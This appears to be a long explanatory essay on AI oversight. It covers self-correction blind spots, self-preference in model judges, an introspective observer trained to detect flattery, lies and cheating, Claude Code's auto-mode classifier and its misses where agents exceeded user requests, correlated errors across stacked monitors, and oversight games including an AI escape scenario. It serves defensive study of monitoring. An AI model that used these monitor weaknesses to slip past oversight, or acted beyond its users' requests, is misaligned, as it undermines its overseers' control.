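A model can also fail to correct its own mistake when nobody asks it for a rating. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues a reply that begins by stating that the answer is 3. Other questions used longer mathematical solutions with errors in the reasoning.

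Tsui compared how often a model reached the right answer in each version:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

For example, one small model recovered from 55.6% of the users' errors and 36.3% of its own on a set of school mathematics problems. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. Across 14 open models that answer without writing out their reasoning first, the average blind spot was 64.5%. The models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of these errors, because they fixed the same errors when a user made them.

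Tsui inserted the errors behind the 64.5% figure, so it doesn't estimate how often models overlook their mistakes in normal use. He also tested mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When a user presented these same mistakes, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest, whether the mistakes appeared in their own output or in a user's message.

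Tsui traces the blind spot to training. Most of the ordinary fine-tuning examples he checked contained none of the words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models typically contained dozens. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models cut its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

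That last result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that extra reasoning didn't cure self-attribution bias, because the tasks differ. Tsui measured whether a model changes course while it is still answering, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates finished work. Tsui's task may also explain why errors that the models hadn't written had such a large effect, since a model has to respond to a user's wrong answer but can leave its own reply as it stands.

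### Do models prefer their own writing?

Earlier research on self-preference tested whether a model prefers its own text to someone else's. Because the two texts differ, a model may prefer its own because that text is better. Self-attribution bias instead concerns two ratings of the same text.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the two weaker models to make them better or worse at recognising their own text, and found that the better a model recognised its text, the more it preferred it. They took this as evidence that models favour their text because they recognise it, though they acknowledged that a correlation couldn't prove it.

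Two years later, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the measured self-preference had another cause. A judge that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so it sometimes picks its own wrong answer by guessing. The researchers took cases where the judge's answer was the worse one and replaced it with a similarly bad answer from another model. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its original choice wasn't evidence of self-preference.

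This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in the repeated experiments. No self-preference remained in the news summary test, where GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's. Some self-preference remained in other tests. On exam questions from MMLU, the large open model Qwen2.5-72B was 19 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answer than another model's.

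### An observer trained inside the model

A model's reports on itself also have an advantage, because the model has access to the computation that produced its behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to use that access by adding a third role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B, beside the user and the assistant. The observer answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. It uses the same model and activations as the assistant, but the questions refer to the assistant in the third person, and the assistant never sees them.

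The researchers first trained the observer on two kinds of question. For the first, it had to predict the assistant's reply to a prompt, and the researchers checked its predictions against real replies. For the second, it had to infer the hidden instruction, such as to speak like a pirate, that the assistant had followed when writing a reply. The researchers later used reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason about harder questions. Throughout, further training kept the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

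The researchers then tested whether the observer could detect flattery, lies, cheating on coding tasks, invented claims, and answers influenced by the model's own values. The table shows the average AUROC across these five tests. AUROC is the chance that a case with the unwanted behaviour gets a higher score than a case without it.

| Who answered the question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer role in the same model | 0.907 |
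| The assistant, with the observer's training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| The assistant, after general training in honesty | 0.864 |
| An outside model that read the transcript | 0.828 |
| A separately trained decoder that read the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| The original assistant, asked a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

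The researchers compare the first and last rows to show the value of access. All of these models learned from the same questions about Qwen, but only the observer shared Qwen's workings. The gap probably exaggerates the benefit, though, because an outside model without this training reached 0.828. The training data may have suited the two trained outside models badly. The observer's lead of about 0.08 over the outside model without this training is the more cautious estimate.

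The evidence also comes from a single model, and the test for cheating had only 40 cases. When the methods reasoned before answering, the observer scored 0.823 and GLM-5.3, a much larger outside model, scored 0.822.

### Access can help while framing hurts

These results are compatible with self-attribution bias because the two studies varied different things. Khullar and colleagues had the same model rate its own work both in a fresh context and as the author, so only the framing changed, not what the model knew. In the other study, the observer has access to the assistant's workings but doesn't have to answer as the author.

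When the observer study varied the framing, its result agreed with theirs. The assistant scored lower than the observer after the same kind of training, and the original assistant did even worse when the researchers asked it a follow-up question. But training mattered more than the role. It raised the score from 0.776 to 0.877, and the separate observer role added another 0.03.

The two studies also looked for different faults. A security hole is visible in a patch, so a reviewer in a fresh context has little need to know how the patch was produced. Flattery is harder to detect from a transcript, because it depends on what the model would have answered if the user had held another opinion. Access to the model's workings should help most with faults like flattery.

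An observer that shares the assistant's weights may also share its faults. Training the observer changed the assistant, and asking the new assistant follow-up questions scored 0.892, up from 0.776. That change helped, but training the assistant badly could also damage the observer. The researchers therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade them.

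### What the auto mode classifier sees

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. It originally asked the user to approve such actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading the requests. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a mode in which a separate classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether to approve these actions (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

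The classifier that judges the agent's work is another instance of Claude and may be the same model as the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent wants to run. The software removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a deletion is safe or that the user has already agreed to it. It also removes the results of earlier commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, because these may contain prompt injections.

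When Anthropic tested other arrangements, showing the classifier the agent's messages and the results of commands made it worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When the classifier saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but blocked others that users had plainly requested. The design Anthropic chose removes the agent's framing of its own actions. Anthropic doesn't mention self-attribution bias in its account, although it thanks Fabien Roger, who co-wrote Khullar's study.

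The software allows harmless actions, such as reading files, without consulting the classifier. It also allows edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. For any other action, the classifier first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block it, without reasoning and under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the same material again with reasoning, and its second answer determines whether the action goes ahead.

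| Checks used | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the wrongful blocks but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 cases in which Claude had tried to do more than an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

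In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a user's request for Claude to "clean up" a set of proposed changes as permission to overwrite the project's history. Better instructions didn't solve the problem without causing others.

A mistaken block does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and can try a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

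According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now also receives information on whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts describe the user's system and don't depend on the agent's account of its work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) similarly recommends that agents grading their own progress base the grade on records in external systems.

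Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks before and after it received this context. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement also held on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It supported the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. Testers rejected only six of the commands that the classifier allowed. They worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

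Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may do this better if they have few other requests to approve, since the testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

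## Several monitors in a row: shared mistakes and who checks the last one

In Anthropic's test of auto mode, the classifier missed about nine of 52 actions that went further than the user wanted. A developer who finds that rate too high could add more monitors. Each one uses computation and blocks some acceptable text, and it reduces misses only if it catches cases the earlier ones missed.

### The arithmetic of layers

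Suppose two monitors read every reply, either can block it, and each misses 10% of the unwanted replies. If their errors are independent, the second monitor misses 10% of the unwanted replies that got past the first, so 1% of all unwanted replies get past both.

Two monitors have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same items more often than chance would give. The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both monitors always fail on the same items. If each monitor misses a share *m* of the unwanted replies and the correlation is *ρ*:

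share missed by both = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, of unwanted replies. The second monitor still catches 90% of all unwanted replies, but only 45% of those the first one missed. Of the 500 unwanted replies in the earlier invented example, about 28 would get through instead of five.

When any one monitor can stop a reply, adding monitors increases the share of acceptable replies that are wrongly blocked. If three monitors each wrongly block 0.5% of acceptable replies and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.995³, or about 1.5%. The figure is lower if their mistakes are correlated, because more of the wrongful blocks then fall on the same replies.

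A developer can also require both monitors to agree before the software blocks anything, as in a cascade. The table compares the two rules for a pair of monitors that each miss 10% of unwanted replies and wrongly block 0.5% of acceptable ones.

| Rule for blocking | Correlation | Unwanted replies missed | Acceptable replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either monitor can block | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| Either monitor can block | 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.75% |
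| Both must agree | 0 | 19% | 0.0025% |
| Both must agree | 0.5 | 14.5% | 0.25% |

Under both rules, correlation has its worst effect on the figure the developer was trying to improve. It raises misses from 1% to 5.5% under the first rule and wrongful blocks from one in 40,000 to one in 400 under the second.

A third monitor may add almost nothing. Suppose every monitor misses the same 5% of unwanted replies, perhaps those in a language none of them handles well, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. One monitor then misses about 10%, two together miss 5.2%, three miss 5.0%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 5%.

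### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

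Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed.

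About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. Working at different universities didn't prevent shared faults, since the ones that the researchers had analysed appeared at both. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people who never speak to each other make mistakes in the same places.

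The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers complained that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

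Language models have revived the idea by removing its main obstacle, the cost of writing a program several times, as *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. On average, groups of three programs that voted were more reliable than single programs. Voting can therefore help even when the programs' failures aren't fully independent, though it helps less than it would if they were.

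### Do language models fail on the same items?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on another. On average, two models chose the same wrong answer on 42% of the questions they both got wrong on the first leaderboard, and on 60% on the second. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

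Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also did so, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, so using both would have added almost no variety. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

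These figures can't be used directly in the formula above. They cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often both are wrong. A monitor that answers only "block" or "allow" has just one possible wrong answer, so two such monitors always agree when both are wrong. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so random choice is a low baseline.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that comes closer to what a developer needs. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent and equally accurate:

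similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two monitors in the first example are each right on 90% of unwanted replies. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. With a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91%. The similarity is the agreement above chance (0.09) divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance (0.18), which is also 0.5. For questions with more than two answers, the full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly.

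Goel and colleagues calculated this for 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. If it continues, monitors will become less independent as they improve, while people find it harder to notice what the monitors miss.

Similarity also affects how models score each other. In a second experiment, nine models judged 39 models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues found a similar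 effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key. That model gave too much credit to weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

Two studies from 2026 measured whole panels of judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

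effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation can't raise the number above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 91% of the time, whereas agreement among nine independent judges would make the answer nearly certain. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member did better than the panel.

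Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human readers, and a third of the items were those the readers disagreed on most. Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, in which judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

### Choosing monitors that differ

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on that kind of choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Each model was wrong on only about 30 pairs, so the correlation is a rough estimate and could plausibly be between 0.42 and 0.68.

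Using models from several companies did little to reduce shared mistakes. The errors of top models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models worked much better, since the average correlation between a top model and a small open one was only 0.07.

That low figure can make a weak monitor surprisingly useful. Suppose a monitor misses 8% of unwanted replies, and the developer adds a second one that is equally good but whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.56. About 4.8% of unwanted replies would get past both. If the second monitor instead missed 34% but had a correlation of only 0.07, about 3.6% would get past both. Hossain and colleagues measured these error rates and correlations, though on choices between answers rather than on blocking. If the weak monitor misjudged acceptable replies as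 often as unwanted ones, it would wrongly block about a third of them, so the developer should use it to select replies for closer review, not to block them on its own.

A majority vote can be less accurate when it includes weaker models, because they sometimes outvote the stronger ones. On the 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three top models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a panel of six top and five small models. On 300 pairs about safety, where the top models had much less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer can't tell in advance which panel will be more accurate, so Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule using a small set of examples with trusted labels.

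### Weaker models that oversee stronger ones

The monitors described so far all read the same reply, so only one of them has to catch a problem. Some researchers instead propose nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, because if an overseer misses a problem in a model, that model would still go on to oversee the next one. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, three steps in a row succeed about 73% of the time.

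Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on such a chain. They had language models play four games, in each of which an overseer faces an opponent that tries to defeat it:

- In Mafia, villagers discuss and vote to find the one hidden enemy among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program.
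- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional company's AI from escaping, while a third model narrates the story and decides who won.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent in each game. They used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which the overseer's chance of winning is:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

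A player rated 400 points higher than its rival should win ten games out of 11. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, and calculated how likely a chain of overseers with the best number of steps would be to succeed.

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds when the final model is 400 points above the first overseer |
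|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The chances generally fall as the gap widens, and in Debate they level off near 50%.

Adding steps to a chain of overseers can raise or lower its chance of success. Suppose the overseer has an 800-point advantage over a model of equal general ability, and general ability counts equally in both roles. A single overseer facing a model 400 points above it wins 91% of the time. Splitting that gap into two steps of 200 points gives each step a 97% chance of success and the whole chain 94%. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps only 6%, because the better odds at each step don't make up for having to win twice.

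Developers can use these games to compare kinds of oversight and look for checks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. More capable models were better judges in Debate and better monitors in Wargames, but hardly better opponents. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained more than the reviewers, mainly because stronger models were better at writing flawed programs that still worked. The flaws were no harder to detect.

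The percentages are a much weaker guide to the chance of controlling a real system. Engels and colleagues told models to play an opponent, and a model that invents an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains by multiplication, which assumes that the steps are independent, but an overseer trained by a flawed one might inherit its blind spots. The results also depend on the rules of each game, such as the number of hidden enemies in Mafia.

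### Who checks the last monitor?

A monitor can make mistakes, so someone should check it. The checker can make mistakes too, so it also needs a checker, and so on without end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, discussed this regress in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. Since the supply of guards is finite, the regress seems to make enforcement impossible.

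Hurwicz thought the regress was a logical possibility but that societies often escape it. Some officials, whom he called "intervenors", obey the rules because of their own ethical standards. Voters can remove the supervisors of corrupt officials, which gives the supervisors a selfish reason to do their job. A physical device, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit, needs no guard. He also imagined three guards in a circle, each watching the next.

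He was mostly concerned with guards who choose to break the rules, whereas the errors in this section are mostly unintentional. Having three models check each other in a circle doesn't help if all three make the same mistake, and a classifier has no career to protect. Its developer does have something to lose, though, and users can act as the voters, as AI Dungeon's players did when they cancelled their subscriptions. But users can react only to errors they notice.

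The regress also doesn't have to continue until every error is checked, because a developer needs only an error rate low enough for the purpose. If three monitors erred independently and each missed 10% of cases, all three would miss only one case in 1,000, and the developer could stop there. Correlated errors are a greater obstacle than the regress, because they can keep the error rate too high however many monitors the developer adds. Using different kinds of models reduces the lowest error rate the developer can reach but doesn't bring it to zero, and someone still has to find out how different the models are.

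**Fixed rules.** A word list is like Hurwicz's tyre spikes. Anyone can check whether it works as written, and it doesn't share a model's errors of judgement. But it can't take context into account, just as the spikes would stop an ambulance. Suppose a word list misses 40% of unwanted replies, as in the earlier example, and a model misses 10%. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 4%, compared with 5.5% for two models that each miss 10% and whose errors correlate at 0.5.

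However, a word filter and a model are unlikely to make independent mistakes when the model also reacts to particular words. Most of the hateful messages that AutoMod missed contained no profanity, so a list of swear words would have missed them too.

Another kind of fixed rule covers what to do when two checks disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed, so nobody had to decide at that moment which program was right. The rule works because a stopped train is usually safe. A chatbot can likewise refuse when its checks disagree, if a refusal does little harm. The rule gives no protection when both checks make the same mistake.

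People who spot-check replies can judge context without sharing a model's training, but reading replies at random finds even fewer misses after two monitors than after a word list. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two monitors, about 28 unwanted replies remain among nearly 99,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about three times in four.

Reading only the replies on which the monitors disagree is quicker but can mislead, because the replies that both monitors miss are never among them. Each monitor catches 450 of the 500 unwanted replies, and both catch about 428, so the second monitor catches 95% of what the first one catches. If the developer assumes that it also catches 95% of what the first one misses, they will estimate that only about one reply gets past both. The true number is 28.

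Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the paid testers of auto mode did, so a few careful reviews are probably more useful than many quick ones.

A developer can measure how often monitors make the same mistakes by running them all on the same set of labelled unwanted replies and counting how many get past every monitor. Even 100 replies are informative. Two monitors that each miss 10% of them should both miss about one reply if their mistakes are independent, and five or six if the correlation is 0.5. The labels have to come from people or reliable facts, because a model that supplies them may share the monitors' mistakes. The replies must also resemble real traffic, and the developer has to repeat the test when the traffic or the models change.

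Measurement becomes impractical when even one miss in a million would be too many. If a set of monitors catches all 300 unwanted replies in a test, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1%. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in a million, the developer would have to test it on about three million unwanted replies and find no misses. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli reach a similar conclusion about software on which lives depend. They argue that no practical experiment can establish that separately written versions of a program fail independently at such low rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it.
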